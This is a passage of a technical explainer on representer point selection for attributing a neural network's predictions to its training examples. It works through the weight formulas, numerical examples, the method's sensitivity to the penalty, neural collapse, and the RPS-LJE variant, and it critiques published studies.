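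For both losses, the derivative with respect to the raw output is the new activated output minus the old one. This suggests a way to construct losses for other activation functions. If $\sigma$ acts on each raw output separately and never decreases, integrating $\sigma(z) - \sigma(z^{\text{old}})$ over $z$ gives a suitable loss. With no activation function, the result is half the squared error, up to a constant.

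Because the refit matches only the activated outputs, it can change the logits of a softmax model. Logits of 5, 4 and 3 give the same probabilities as logits of 1, 0 and −1, but the penalty is smaller for the second set because it requires smaller weights. At the stationary point, each example's importance weights add up to exactly zero across the classes, so the refitted logits of every input do too. If the original "cat" logit is 5, the representer values for "cat" might therefore add up to about 1. The decomposition keeps the differences between classes, which determine the prediction, and drops any amount shared by all the logits.

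### What the refitted weights measure

The importance weight is still the negative derivative of the loss divided by $2\lambda n$. With the new loss, it becomes

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{p^{\text{old}}_{ij} - p^{\text{new}}_{ij}}{2\lambda n}$$

The weight measures how far the refitted layer falls short of the original on that example. The penalty moves the refitted layer slightly away from the original, so some difference always remains.

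When $\lambda$ is smaller, the penalty is weaker, so the refitted layer imitates the original more closely and the differences shrink. The denominator shrinks too, so the weights need not shrink. For example, a model has one feature and one output, which the function $1/(1 + e^{-z})$ turns into a probability. The original layer is the number 1, and the two training examples have features 1 and 2, so their old probabilities are 0.731 and 0.881. The table shows the results of refitting at three strengths of the penalty.

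| $\lambda$ | Refitted layer | Old minus new probability, example 1 | Old minus new probability, example 2 | $2\lambda n$ | Weight, example 1 | Weight, example 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.653 | 0.07336 | 0.09393 | 0.4 | 0.183 | 0.235 |
| 0.01 | 0.941 | 0.01175 | 0.01295 | 0.04 | 0.294 | 0.324 |
| 0.001 | 0.994 | 0.001264 | 0.001355 | 0.004 | 0.316 | 0.339 |

As $\lambda$ approaches zero, the refitted layer approaches 1 and the weights approach 0.319 and 0.341. In practice, $\lambda$ cannot be arbitrarily small because the differences eventually become as small as the computer's rounding errors. Dividing by a tiny $\lambda$ magnifies those errors, along with any leftover gradient.

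The formula doesn't include the training labels, which affect the weights only through the original network that learned from them. Suppose a picture of a cat is mislabelled "dog", but the original network still gives "cat" a probability of 0.9. The refitted layer will usually give a slightly lower probability, say 0.88. The picture then has a positive weight for "cat" and is excitatory for the "cat" logit of similar pictures, even though the explanation labels it "dog".

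Training examples about which the original network is almost certain tend to get small weights, *whether or not the network is right about them*. This is because a small change in a logit changes the probability $p$ by about $p(1-p)$ times as much, which is 0.25 when $p$ is 0.5 but only 0.01 when $p$ is 0.99. If the weights are instead based on labels, the examples that the network gets confidently wrong have the largest weights.

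### Weights from a different loss

The decomposition holds only if the weights come from the same loss that the layer minimised. Not every later paper writes it that way. Sui and colleagues refit the layer to the original network's outputs, but in their formula for the weights the loss compares the new outputs with the labels. For a softmax classifier, this would give $(y_{ij} - p^{\text{new}}_{ij})/(2\lambda n)$, and the terms would add up to

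$$z^{\text{new}}_j(x_t) + \frac{1}{2\lambda}\,g_j^{\top} f_t, \qquad g_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(y_{ij} - p^{\text{old}}_{ij}\big)\,f_i$$

The second term is an error that can be large, depending on how far the original layer was from a stationary point of the loss without a penalty. If the original developers had trained to convergence with the same penalty, $g_j$ would be $2\lambda$ times the original row and the error would equal the entire original logit, so the sum would be roughly twice what it should be.

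The choice of loss also changes the ranking. In the CIFAR-10 case, where $2\lambda n$ is 100, if the original network gives a mislabelled picture's label a probability of 0.02 and the refitted layer gives it 0.021, the picture's weight for that label is −0.00001 under the imitation loss and 0.0098 under the label loss. The second weight is almost a thousand times larger and has the opposite sign. An experiment that uses the size of the weights to find mislabelled data could therefore have very different results depending on the formula in its code. Sui and colleagues may not have run the printed formula, since their released code adapts the original program for Representer Point Selection.

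Hammoudeh and Lowd also use the label loss, but they describe freezing the earlier layers and training the final one further until it converges, and do not mention imitation. Their formula is correct if that training uses the labels and the penalty. It then explains a classifier retrained on the labels, whose predictions may differ more from the original model's than an imitation's would.

The way a program averages the loss can also affect the weights. Shiina18's code correctly uses the original probabilities as targets, but its PyTorch loss averages over the classes as well as the examples by default. Its formula for the weights divides only by the number of examples, so with ten classes every weight is ten times too large. The ranking doesn't change, because all the weights are off by the same factor, but the representer values no longer add up to the logit.

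### How closely the new layer matches the old one

Yeh and colleagues tested the procedure on VGG-16, a 16-layer image classifier already trained on CIFAR-10. They refitted its final layer with $\lambda = 0.001$, applied softmax to the sums of representer values, and compared the results with the network's actual output. The correlation was almost 1 for both training and test images, and the whole procedure took less than a minute.

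This correlation is weaker evidence than it sounds, because most of the points in the paper's plots lie near probabilities of 0 and 1. If a network is nearly certain about most pictures, agreement on those alone pushes the correlation close to 1, even if the probabilities in between are some way off. Probabilities also hide differences in the logits. With two classes, a lead of 8 and a lead of 12 both give a probability above 0.999, but the second lead is 50% larger, so there is more to divide among the training examples. The paper's notation also suggests that the "actual" output came from the refitted layer rather than the original, though this is unclear. If it did, the test would show that the refitted layer had reached a stationary point, but not how well it imitates the original.

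A more informative check would count the test inputs whose predicted class changes after refitting and compare the differences between each input's logits before and after. If the match is good enough, the network's owner could deploy the refitted layer, which has the same size and speed as the old one. The explanations would then apply to the model that makes the decisions.

The user has to choose $\lambda$. According to Yeh and colleagues, a small value brings the outputs arbitrarily close to the original model's but may take long to converge. DEEL's documentation calls for "strong" regularisation, although the theorem needs only a positive $\lambda$ and a strong penalty makes the imitation worse. The choice affects which training examples rank highest, and the closeness of the outputs isn't enough to determine which value to use. *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution*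 (2025) finds that most attribution methods are sensitive to some of their settings, and proposes a way to choose the regularisation term of influence functions without retraining. It judges the choice by how well the scores predict the effects of retraining on other subsets of the data, which representer values aren't meant to predict.

### Time and memory

Refitting the layer and explaining 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures would take under two minutes at the speeds Yeh and colleagues measured in 2018, while influence functions would take about three days. For 1,000 photographs from Animals with Attributes, the times would be about three and a half minutes and two days. One reviewer called the speed the main reason for enthusiasm about the paper.

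With $n$ training examples, $d$ features and $c$ classes, each pass of the refit takes about $n \times d \times c$ multiplications, and about as many again for the gradient. Garima and colleagues note that the line search needs the full batch, meaning all the training examples at once. For 50,000 pictures, 512 features and 10 classes, $n \times d \times c$ is 256 million, and a modern graphics card does that many multiplications in a fraction of a second. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training pictures in 1,000 classes, and ResNet-50, the network that Yeh and colleagues used for the animal photographs, has 2,048 features, so each pass takes about 10,000 times as many multiplications.

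Memory grows in the same way. At four bytes per number, the CIFAR-10 features take up about 100 megabytes and the importance weights 2 megabytes. For ImageNet, the features take up 10.5 gigabytes and the weights 5 gigabytes. According to Hammoudeh and Lowd, explaining a test input takes time proportional to $n$ and memory proportional to $n$ plus the number of network parameters, with no extra storage, but they treat $d$ as a constant. Without stored features, the network has to process the whole training set again for each new batch of test inputs. A search index over the vectors $\alpha_{ij} f_i$ could find the top examples for a class without computing every inner product, and DEEL's library lets users replace its default linear search with another method.

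Hammoudeh and Lowd report that FastIF, a later method for computing influence functions faster, halved the time of the slowest step on average. Another algorithm sped up influence functions by three to four orders of magnitude. If that gain carried over to this network, they would take between 0.03 and 0.3 seconds per CIFAR-10 image instead of 267, about the same as the 0.10 seconds for representer values.

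Much of the gap also disappears if influence functions use only the final layer, as representer points do. Garima and colleagues did this for a CIFAR-10 network, ResNet-56, and computed the inverse Hessian directly. The final layer of that network has only 64 features and 10 classes, so the Hessian is about 640 by 640. A computer can invert it in well under a second and reuse the inverse for every test input. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the Hessian would have about two million rows and columns, which is far too large to store, so representer points keep a clear advantage there. The variant that Sui and colleagues proposed in 2021 loses part of that advantage because, according to DEEL, it has to compute products with the inverse Hessian, although it needs no surrogate layer.

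## What have representer values revealed about real models?

Most of the published findings come from one network. Yeh and colleagues took a pre-trained ResNet-50, trained it further on Animals with Attributes until it classified over 90 per cent of the test photographs correctly, and refitted its final layer. They then chose some test photographs and judged by eye whether the top-ranked training photographs for each made sense. Researchers in a 2026 study of wild gorillas went further and checked their attributions by retraining the linear classifier being explained with one gorilla left out at a time.

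### Antelopes classified as deer

The network misclassified 15 of the 181 antelope photographs in the test set, 12 of them as deer. According to the paper, the same four training photographs were among the top inhibitory examples for all 12 (or "almost all", according to the figure's caption). All four contain antelopes but are labeled as a different animal, such as a zebra or an elephant.

Yeh and colleagues infer that the network learned from photographs like these to lower the antelope score. If a photograph labelled "elephant" also contains antelopes, any probability the network gives to "antelope" increases the loss. The network would then learn to suppress that class whenever small antelopes appear next to a large object. They suggest training the network to predict several labels per photograph, or removing the confusing photographs from the training set.

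The weights alone support a weaker conclusion. For a refitted layer, the formula for the weights doesn't use the labels. A ResNet-50's features are never negative, so an inhibitory photograph must have a negative weight for "antelope", which means that the refitted layer gives that class a *higher* probability than the original network did. The original network therefore rated "antelope" unusually low on these four photographs, whose features resemble those of the 12 test photographs. This is consistent with the inference about labels, but the weights could look the same if the antelopes were too small for the network to detect. The researchers found the conflicting labels by looking at the photographs.

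A low antelope score also doesn't explain why the network chose "deer" over "antelope", because that choice depends on the difference between the two logits, and a photograph labelled "elephant" will usually lower the deer logit too. If the four photographs together lowered the antelope logit by 0.30 and the deer logit by 0.25, they would account for 0.05 of deer's lead over antelope. The paper doesn't report the actual reduction for either logit.

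It also doesn't report whether the same four photographs ranked high for the 166 antelopes that the network classified correctly. They may well have, because a training example has the same weight for every test input and photographs of antelopes tend to have similar features. If so, the four photographs would not distinguish the 12 errors from the correct classifications. *Data-centric Prediction Explanation via Kernelized Stein Discrepancy* (2024) repeats a related criticism from Sui and colleagues that the method's explanations are coarse and describe a class more than an individual input.

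Yeh and colleagues offer one piece of supporting evidence. The network also predicted "deer" for one of the four training photographs, so they expected that most of the training antelopes it misclassified would be mistaken for deer. It misclassified 8 of the 863 training antelopes, 6 of them as deer, which matches their expectation. But the expectation would also have held if antelopes and deer simply look alike and there was no labelling problem.

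A direct test would relabel or remove the four photographs, retrain the network and count how many of the 12 errors disappear. It would need several retrainings, since two runs on identical data can differ, and a control that removes four ordinary photographs of zebras and elephants instead. Four photographs may be too few to make a measurable difference. The paper's introduction describes the dataset as "rife with" such cases but doesn't count them, so a better test would find and correct them all. A version that takes less compute would keep the features fixed and train only the final layer on the corrected labels. Imitating the original network's outputs again wouldn't work, because they already reflect the old labels. Yeh and colleagues report none of these experiments.

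*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* reports a similar error and another whose cause was known. Its method ranks training images by the cosine between loss gradients, so its results are not evidence about representer values. A ResNet-18 classified a sheep as a dog, and the two most harmful training images were a dalmatian and a photograph containing both a dog and a sheep. Separately, the researchers added a red square to the training photographs of sheep and trained the network to tell sheep from cows. It then often classified sheep without the square as cows. For one such error, the most influential training image was a sheep with the square, and a heatmap over that image highlighted the square. The researchers knew this was the correct cause because they had added the square themselves, but no one has that certainty about the antelopes.

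### Bears, a rhinoceros and a film review

In the comparison on the grizzly bears and the rhinoceros, Yeh and colleagues computed influence functions for the last layer only, so both methods used the same features. Influence functions still identified no useful training examples for the rhinoceros.

The paper's appendix suggests a possible reason. Influence functions measure the effect on the loss, which is almost flat for an input that the network classifies with near certainty, so the influence values can become small enough for the computer to round them to zero. In the appendix's two-dimensional toy dataset, which has a wide gap between the classes, every training example had an influence of exactly zero on the chosen test input. Representer values still picked out examples from both classes near the boundary. Influence values were also zero for over 30 per cent of the CIFAR-10 test images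 in the paper, although it doesn't say whether the rhinoceros was one of them. An influence function for the logit instead of the loss would avoid part of the problem, because the logit's gradient doesn't vanish when the network is certain.

Yeh and colleagues also compared representer values and influence functions with plain distance between images, using a VGG-16 network and a test image from CIFAR-10. Both methods separated the classes, which distance alone didn't do, and both showed images of dogs as helpful and images of horses as harmful.

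In further examples from the animal photographs, the training photographs with positive values all belonged to the test photograph's class, and those with negative values belonged to other classes. This is weak evidence that an explanation is good, because with a refitted layer and non-negative features, the sign of a representer value mostly follows from the class the network predicts for the training example. The chosen photographs also resembled the test photograph in other ways, which is more informative.

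The paper's only example with text is preliminary. The model, an LSTM (a network that reads text word by word and carries a memory along), classified film reviews as favourable or unfavourable with 87.5 per cent accuracy. The researchers refitted its final layer and printed the top positive and top negative examples for one test review, in which an angry viewer complains about a horror sequel. The network correctly classified this review as unfavourable. The top positive example was a scathing review of a television series, and the top negative example was a review labelled favourable.

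Yeh and colleagues explain that the negative words in the favourable review describe a character in the film and don't express the reviewer's opinion. This is only partly true of the printed extract, where the reviewer also complains that a character from an earlier instalment is missing and that the new one is hard to care about. The review may instead be mixed and hard for the network to classify. Deleting the sentences about the character and recomputing the similarity would help decide between the two explanations, but the paper reports only this one example.

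### Splitting a sensitivity map

A *sensitivity map* is a heatmap of the derivatives of a logit with respect to each pixel of the input. Because the logit is a sum over training examples, its derivative is too. The importance weights and the training examples' features don't depend on the test input, so differentiating both sides of the decomposition gives

$$\frac{\partial z_j(x_t)}{\partial x_t} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_{ij}\,\frac{\partial\,(f_i^{\top} f_t)}{\partial x_t}$$

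Each term is a map with one value for every pixel of the test input. Each value shows how much changing that pixel would make the test input more or less similar to training example $i$, scaled by that example's weight.

The earlier model with three training examples illustrates this if its features come from two pixels, $a$ and $b$, through the feature map $f = (a^2, b)$. Training inputs of $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$ give the same features as before, so the weights are still 0.25, −0.75 and 0.5. For a test input with $a = b = 1$, the three maps are $(0.5, 0)$, $(0, -0.75)$ and $(1, 0.5)$. Their sum, $(1.5, -0.25)$, equals the derivative of the model's output, $0.75a^2 - 0.25b$, at this input. The first training example contributes only to the sensitivity at pixel $a$, and the second only to the sensitivity at pixel $b$.

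Yeh and colleagues split the sensitivity maps of two test photographs, a zebra and a moose, into parts contributed by individual training photographs, and show the parts for the four most influential ones. They computed the maps with SmoothGrad, which averages the derivatives over several copies of the input with random noise added. The split still holds after averaging because it holds for each noisy copy.

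The zebra's full map focused mainly on its face. Of the four partial maps, the one most focused on the head came from the training photograph with the clearest view of a zebra's face. The other three put relatively more emphasis on the background. For the moose, three training photographs showed the animal's body distinctly, and their maps highlighted the moose more than the map for the fourth, which contained more background. The researchers conclude that a training photograph contributes sensitivity to whatever it shows most clearly. This is a reasonable reading of eight maps, but they didn't test it, for example by covering the face and checking which representer values fall.

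These maps cover the test photograph, so they can't show which parts of a training photograph make it similar. For the antelopes, it matters more whether the four training photographs resembled the test antelopes because of the antelopes in them or because of the grass. One could differentiate the feature similarity with respect to the training photograph instead. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* does the equivalent for its gradient-based score and checks its maps on CIFAR-10. The researchers kept the 20 per cent of a training image's pixels that the map rated highest, replaced the others with the dataset's average, and trained the network on the result for one step. Over 1,000 pairs of training and test images, the loss on the test image fell by an average of 0.078, whereas it rose by 0.083 when they kept a random 20 per cent of the pixels.

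### The sex of gorillas

Conservation researchers use *re-identification* models to recognise individual wild animals in camera-trap photographs. *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?* applies representer points to such a model for western lowland gorillas. The model's developers had fine-tuned DINOv3, an image model, to place photographs of the same gorilla close together and photographs of different gorillas far apart. The dataset had 45,232 images of 132 gorillas. Training never used the gorillas' sex, and the study tested whether the model had learned to represent it anyway.

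The researchers trained a *probe*, a linear classifier that predicts a gorilla's sex from the activations inside the re-identification model. The probe suits the representer theorem unusually well because it is a single linear layer on fixed features, trained with an L2 penalty, so no layer has to be refitted. On gorillas that neither the probe nor the re-identification model had seen in training, the probe gave a random male image a higher "male" score than a random female image about 91 per cent of the time.

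The study then identified the smallest set of training images that accounted for 90 per cent of the total attribution for the probe's predictions. Blackbacks, males that have not fully matured, were about four times as common in this set as in the training data. A second probe, a support vector machine, showed the same pattern, and the same ten individuals were the most over-represented for both.

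The researchers attribute this to blackbacks being hard to classify. Adult females and silverbacks, the fully mature males, are easy to tell apart, but blackbacks can look like adult females. A separate test supports this explanation. When the researchers scored each gorilla with a probe trained on all the others, most blackbacks fell between the two groups. The explanation also follows from the formula for the weights, because an example's weight is proportional to its remaining error. A list of the images that the probe fits worst would probably have shown much the same over-representation, without using feature similarities.

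To check whether these gorillas were also necessary, the study retrained the probe with one individual's images removed at a time. The 91 per cent figure changed by at most 1.6 percentage points. The individuals with the highest attribution also ranked highest in this test, but removing some of them improved the probe. A large share in the probe's predictions therefore didn't mean that a gorilla's images were necessary, or even helpful.

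The attribution explains the probe that the researchers added, not the re-identification model's own decisions. To connect the two, they added the probe's "male" or "female" direction to the model's activations. At a moderate strength, this changed the closest match from a gorilla of the same sex to one of the opposite sex for 24 per cent of the photographs, compared with less than 4 per cent for random directions. The model therefore uses information about sex when it compares gorillas.

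The gorilla study's most practical finding came from pixel maps made with DualXDA, a descendant of representer point selection. Most maps highlighted the face and sex-related anatomy, but those of nursing females often highlighted the infant as well. The probe may have learned that a gorilla with an infant is female, which would be unreliable when an infant is near a male.

The evidence for this shortcut is limited because the maps for different training images were often nearly identical. The researchers attribute this to the maps being calculated from the model's features, which point in similar directions for most gorillas. Ten maps that highlight the infant may therefore provide little more evidence than one. The researchers call the shortcut "potential" and don't report how masking out the infant affects the probe's score.

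## Why do different inputs get the same explanation, and why does it change with the penalty?

Sui and colleagues found two faults in representer points by using them to explain a small ResNet trained to tell cars from horses on roughly 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures. Four test pictures of cars, numbers 3, 8, 12 and 16, all received the same explanation: training pictures 1499, 3291 and 3749, in that order. The researchers then refitted the final layer with different penalties, looking only at test picture 3.

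| $\lambda$ | First | Second | Third |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.00001 | 4622 | 1612 | 4947 |
| 0.0001 | 1499 | 3291 | 3749 |
| 0.01 | 4275 | 3291 | 1499 |
| 0.1 | 4275 | 3749 | 3112 |

Every row uses the same network and test picture. Different inputs can also share an explanation that changes with the penalty. According to the paper's supplement, the four cars had the same top training example as each other at each of five penalties between 0.001 and 10, but as the penalty changed, that example went from number 1499 to 4275, then to 3112 and 610.

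The same thing happened with film reviews. An LSTM classified two quite different reviews as favourable, and both explanations listed training reviews 9112, 3704 and 4000. A more direct test in the supplement replaces one word of a training review with a synonym ("good" with "great", for instance) and generates an explanation for the altered review. In all three cases shown, representer points ranked an unrelated review first, where the original should have been.

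### Why the ranking barely depends on the input

An inner product is the product of two lengths and the cosine of the angle between the vectors, so a representer value has four factors:

$$\alpha_{ij}\, f_i^{\top} f_t = \alpha_{ij}\,\lVert f_i\rVert \cdot \lVert f_t\rVert \cdot \cos\theta_{it}$$

The length of the test input's features, $\lVert f_t\rVert$, multiplies every value in the list, so it can't change the order. A training example's weight and the length of its features are the same for every test input. Only the cosine can make the ranking differ between inputs, and within a class the cosines may all be close to 1.

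The following numbers are invented. They describe three training pictures of cars and two test pictures whose feature vectors have length 1.

| Training picture | Weight times length | Cosine, test 1 | Cosine, test 2 | Value, test 1 | Value, test 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

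Picture C is almost a duplicate of the first test picture but still ranks last. It would need a cosine above 16 to rank above A, and a cosine can't exceed 1.

Sui and colleagues call the part that belongs to the training example the "dominant term". The evidence that it dominates is a plot for the car and horse network, in which an example's rank in the explanation rises closely with the size of that term. Their algebra doesn't show this, because it only regroups the product.

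The weights vary so much because they are proportional to the remaining errors, and softmax makes an error shrink roughly exponentially as the correct class's lead grows. If "car" leads "horse" by 7.3 on one training picture of a car and by 5 on another, the first picture's error is about ten times smaller. Hammoudeh and Lowd report that loss gradients can differ in size by several orders of magnitude across a training set, and they call the resulting neglect of well-fitted examples a "low-loss penalty". Refitting the layer doesn't avoid this problem.

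Pezeshkpour, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods for NLP*, studied the effect on BERT, a transformer for text. Their model judged whether one sentence follows from another, and it sometimes answered yes because the two sentences shared words. A useful explanation of such an error would list training pairs that also share many words. The average overlap in the ten highest-ranked training pairs was 0.35 for representer points, compared with 0.40 for randomly chosen pairs. Ranking by the cosine between features gave 0.56. The unweighted inner product gave 0.44, so the varying lengths of the feature vectors seem to account for part of the problem.

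### Does neural collapse contribute?

Late in training, the last-layer features of each class draw together around their mean. Papyan, Han and Donoho described this as *neural collapse* in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020). They found that the variation within classes falls relative to the variation between them as training continues.

The ratio can become very small. *Neural Collapse for Unconstrained Feature Model under Cross-entropy Loss with Imbalanced Data* (2023) reports that after 1,000 passes through the training set, the ratio's logarithm was near −10 for every combination of network and dataset except a VGG11 network on CIFAR-10, where it was about −6. If these are natural logarithms, a value of −6 means a ratio of about 0.0025.

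But complete collapse wouldn't produce the lists that Sui and colleagues saw. If all training pictures of cars had identical features, they would also have identical logits and weights for "car", and they would all tie for first place. A repeated ranking requires features close enough for the cosines to be nearly equal, but far enough apart for the exponential to spread out the weights.

Real networks appear to be in this intermediate state. According to *Perturbation Analysis of Neural Collapse* (2022), the deepest features of practical networks vary less within a class than those of earlier layers, but they don't collapse exactly. *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* (2023) describes networks trained on CIFAR-10 with merged labels, such as one label for both airplanes and dogs. Their features showed signs of collapse, but also structure that collapse doesn't explain.

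Neural collapse is therefore a plausible contributor, but these studies didn't rank training examples, so the link remains an inference. Sui and colleagues fine-tuned an already trained network on cars and horses for only 20 passes, and they don't report how tightly its features clustered. One could test the link by computing explanations at several points during one training run and checking whether the lists within a class overlap more as the features cluster more tightly. Another test would use features from an earlier layer, since collapse is weaker in intermediate layers (*Topological Neural Collapse*, 2026).

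### Why the penalty changes the ranking

The penalty determines which training examples get large weights. With a weak penalty, the refitted layer stays close to the original, and the largest gaps between old and new probabilities tend to occur where the original network was unsure. A very strong penalty shrinks the refitted layer almost to zero. With two classes, every new probability is then close to 0.5, so the gap is about 0.5 for every example the original network was certain about. The weights become nearly equal in size, and the ranking of the training examples depends on the lengths of the feature vectors and the angles between them.

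A model with one feature and one output shows how the explanation changes with the penalty. The original layer has a single weight of 1, and the two training examples have feature values of 1 and 6, so the original model gives them probabilities of 0.731 and 0.998. The test input has a feature value of 1, so its logit after refitting equals the refitted weight.

| $\lambda$ | Refitted layer | Representer value, example 1 | Representer value, example 2 |
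| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.001 | 0.986 | 0.671 | 0.315 |
| 0.1 | 0.594 | 0.217 | 0.377 |

The first example contributes most under the weak penalty because the original network's prediction for it was less confident. Under the stronger penalty, the second example contributes more than the first because its feature is six times as large.

A correlation between outputs can't detect this. In the example, every refitted logit is a fixed multiple of the original logit, so the correlation between them is exactly 1 at both penalties. In the supplement, the car and horse network's predictions have a correlation of 0.999 with the sums of representer values at all five penalties from 0.00001 to 0.1. As with the VGG-16 network, this is weak evidence, because a network that classifies every test picture correctly probably has outputs in two well-separated groups.

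*Sample based Explanations via Generalized Representers* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2023) proves that different sets of weights can produce exactly the same function, so even a perfect match would not determine a unique explanation. Let $K$ be the table of similarities between all pairs of training examples. Adding any vector $v$ with $Kv = 0$ to the weights changes no prediction on any input. Adding such a vector to the weights of the earlier three-example model gives the alternative weights 0.75, −0.25 and 0, which make the first example the most heavily weighted instead of the second.

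The freedom is much greater in a real network. A ResNet like the one Sui and colleagues used has 64 features in its final layer. With 10,000 training pictures, the weights can be changed in at least 9,936 independent ways without changing any output. Tsai and colleagues use the weights given by the derivative of the loss, because these measure how sensitive the loss is to each prediction. That is a sensible convention, but other weights would produce the same outputs. Anyone who presents a list of representer points should at least check whether the list changes when the penalty does.

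### The version without a penalty

Sui and colleagues proposed a replacement, *RPS-LJE* (representer point selection with a local Jacobian expansion), which leaves the trained final layer unchanged. The method applies to any number of classes, but the derivation is easier to follow for a single output. Let $w$ be the weights of the trained final layer and $\bar g(w)$ the average gradient of the loss at $w$, without the penalty.

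1. Assume that training has almost converged, so that $\bar g(w) \approx 0$.
2. Take one small step of gradient *ascent*, to a nearby layer with a slightly higher loss: $w' = w + \gamma\,\bar g(w)$. The number $\gamma$ is the learning rate.
3. Approximate the gradient at $w$ from its value at $w'$. The Hessian $H'$, computed at $w'$, shows how fast the gradient changes, so a first-order Taylor expansion gives $0 \approx \bar g(w') + H'(w - w')$.
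4. Solve for the trained layer: $w \approx w' - H'^{-1}\,\bar g(w')$.
5. Write the average gradient as a sum over training examples, $\bar g(w') = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i e_i f_i$, where $e_i$ is the derivative of the loss on example $i$ with respect to its output. Then take the inner product with the test input's features.

The result is a sum with one term per training example:

$$z(x_t) \approx \sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\frac{1}{n}\,w'^{\top} f_t \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\,e_i\, f_i^{\top} H'^{-1} f_t\right]$$

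The new explanations differed between inputs. The top training examples were 3749, 4681 and 4947 for test picture 3, and 168, 2773 and 3112 for test picture 8. Pictures 3 and 16 still shared a top example, but the rest of their lists differed. The top three for picture 3 stayed the same at all four learning rates between 0.0005 and 0.01. In the synonym test, RPS-LJE and influence functions both put the original review first each time. RPS-LJE was also slightly better than the original method at finding wrong labels.

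Sui and colleagues go one step further and write each term as a weight times the ordinary feature similarity, with

$$\alpha_i = \frac{w'}{n f_i} - \frac{1}{n} H'^{-1} e_i$$

where dividing by $f_i$ means dividing by each entry in turn. This step is not valid in general. The inverse Hessian is a matrix that stands between the two feature vectors, and it can't move outside their product. The division fails if any feature is zero, as many are after a ReLU, and it doesn't cancel correctly even when none is. With $w' = (1,1)$, $f_i = (1,2)$ and $f_t = (1,1)$, the first part should contribute $w'^{\top} f_t = 2$ before dividing by $n$, but the printed formula gives $1.5 \times 3 = 4.5$.

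The sum in brackets doesn't have this problem. Sui and colleagues attribute the more individual rankings to the inverse Hessian in the *weights*, but in this sum the inverse Hessian changes the *similarity*. Tsai and colleagues write influence functions the same way, with the loss derivative as the importance weight and the inverse Hessian inside the kernel.

Including the inverse Hessian in the similarity suppresses what most training examples have in common, so the ranking can follow their differences. In a small invented case, half the training examples have features $(10, 1)$ and half have $(10, -1)$. The whole class shares the first entry, so only the second distinguishes the examples. For a test input with features $(10, 1)$, the ordinary similarities are 101 and 99, so a modest difference in the examples' weights would decide their order. With squared error, the Hessian has 100 and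 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Its inverse divides the product of the first entries by 100 and leaves the product of the second entries unchanged, so the similarities become 2 and 0. For a test input with features $(10, -1)$, they are 0 and 2.

### How much does the repair change?

The first term in the brackets, $w'^{\top} f_t / n$, is the same for every training example, so it can't affect the ranking. But it accounts for almost the whole logit, because $w'$ is close to the trained layer.

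In the three-example model without a penalty, the layer is $(4/3, -2/3)$ and the gradient is zero, so the ascent step doesn't move the layer. For the test input $(2, 1)$, the prediction is 2, and RPS-LJE divides it as follows.

| Training features | Equal share | Specific term | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 0) | 2/3 | −1/3 | 1/3 |
| (0, 1) | 2/3 | 0 | 2/3 |
| (1, 1) | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1 |

The specific terms add up to zero, so the equal shares make up the entire prediction. The second training example gets a third of the credit, even though its specific term is zero. The first looks excitatory only because its equal share outweighs a negative specific term. Any list of scores could be made to add up to a logit by dividing the missing amount equally among the training examples. So the close agreement between the sums and the network's outputs is weak evidence for the individual terms.

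The stability across learning rates is also less informative than it looks. With a gradient of length 0.001 and a learning rate of 0.01, the step moves the layer by 0.00001, which would hardly change any ranking. An optimiser such as Adam, which Sui and colleagues also allow, moves each number in the layer by about the learning rate even when the gradient is tiny, but that is at most 0.01 in this test.

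Without the equal shares, an RPS-LJE score is nearly an influence function for the final layer. *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence* (Yeh, Taly and colleagues, 2022) describes the two as very similar. Sui and colleagues acknowledge the resemblance and name two differences. Influence functions multiply each score by a factor that depends on the test input's loss, whereas RPS-LJE adds the equal share. Influence functions also take their derivatives at the trained layer, while RPS-LJE takes them at the shifted one. Sui and colleagues call both differences subtle and cite this as a reason the methods give similar explanations for pictures.

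For a model with two classes, the first difference can at most reverse a list, because adding the same number to every score keeps the order, and multiplying every score by the same number keeps it or, if the number is negative, reverses it. The second difference almost disappears when the shift is tiny. This fits the results for three test pictures of cars and horses, where RPS-LJE and influence functions chose the same four inhibitory examples and at least three of the same four excitatory ones.

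The supplement compares how the two methods order their top examples. The median rank correlation was 1.0 for both the pictures and the film reviews, but −0.14 for a third task, in which an ensemble of decision trees predicted credit risk. Sui and colleagues attribute such disagreements to the additive and multiplicative factors. Those factors could reverse a list but not otherwise reorder it, so at least part of the disagreement probably has another source, which may be how the program computes the inverse Hessian or the printed weights, whose first part varies between training examples.

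RPS-LJE may also inherit a weakness of influence functions, which favour poorly fitted examples too. *RelatIF* (2020) reports that, for a small CIFAR-10 network, the five most influential training examples for each of 10,000 test pictures came from a set of only 4,869, so each example in that set appeared in about ten lists on average. In the test with overlapping words, Pezeshkpour and colleagues got 0.44 from last-layer influence functions, hardly better than random. Hammoudeh and Lowd consider RPS-LJE less affected by large losses than the original method. But for the film reviews and the credit data, Sui and colleagues first removed every training example that the model had misclassified, because such examples naturally have large gradients. The explanations for those two tasks therefore can't show whether RPS-LJE would have avoided these examples on its own.

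*RelatIF* divides each influence score by the size of the change that the training example causes in the parameters. Hammoudeh and Lowd propose dividing every gradient by its length. Applying their method to representer points for a single logit would leave only a sign and a cosine for each training example. The ranking would then be specific to the input, but the values would no longer add up to the logit.

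The derivation also depends on an approximation that can fail for a confident classifier. Hammoudeh and Lowd write that RPS-LJE doesn't need a stationary point, but its first step assumes that the gradient is close to zero. Sui and colleagues name early stopping as an exception to this assumption. Even with a small gradient, the approximation can fail because the Hessian may be equally small. Suppose a two-class model has one training example, whose feature is 1, and a trained layer with a single weight of 8. The gradient is about −0.0003 and the Hessian about 0.0003, so the correction in the fourth step is close to 1, and the method reconstructs a logit of about 9 instead of 8.

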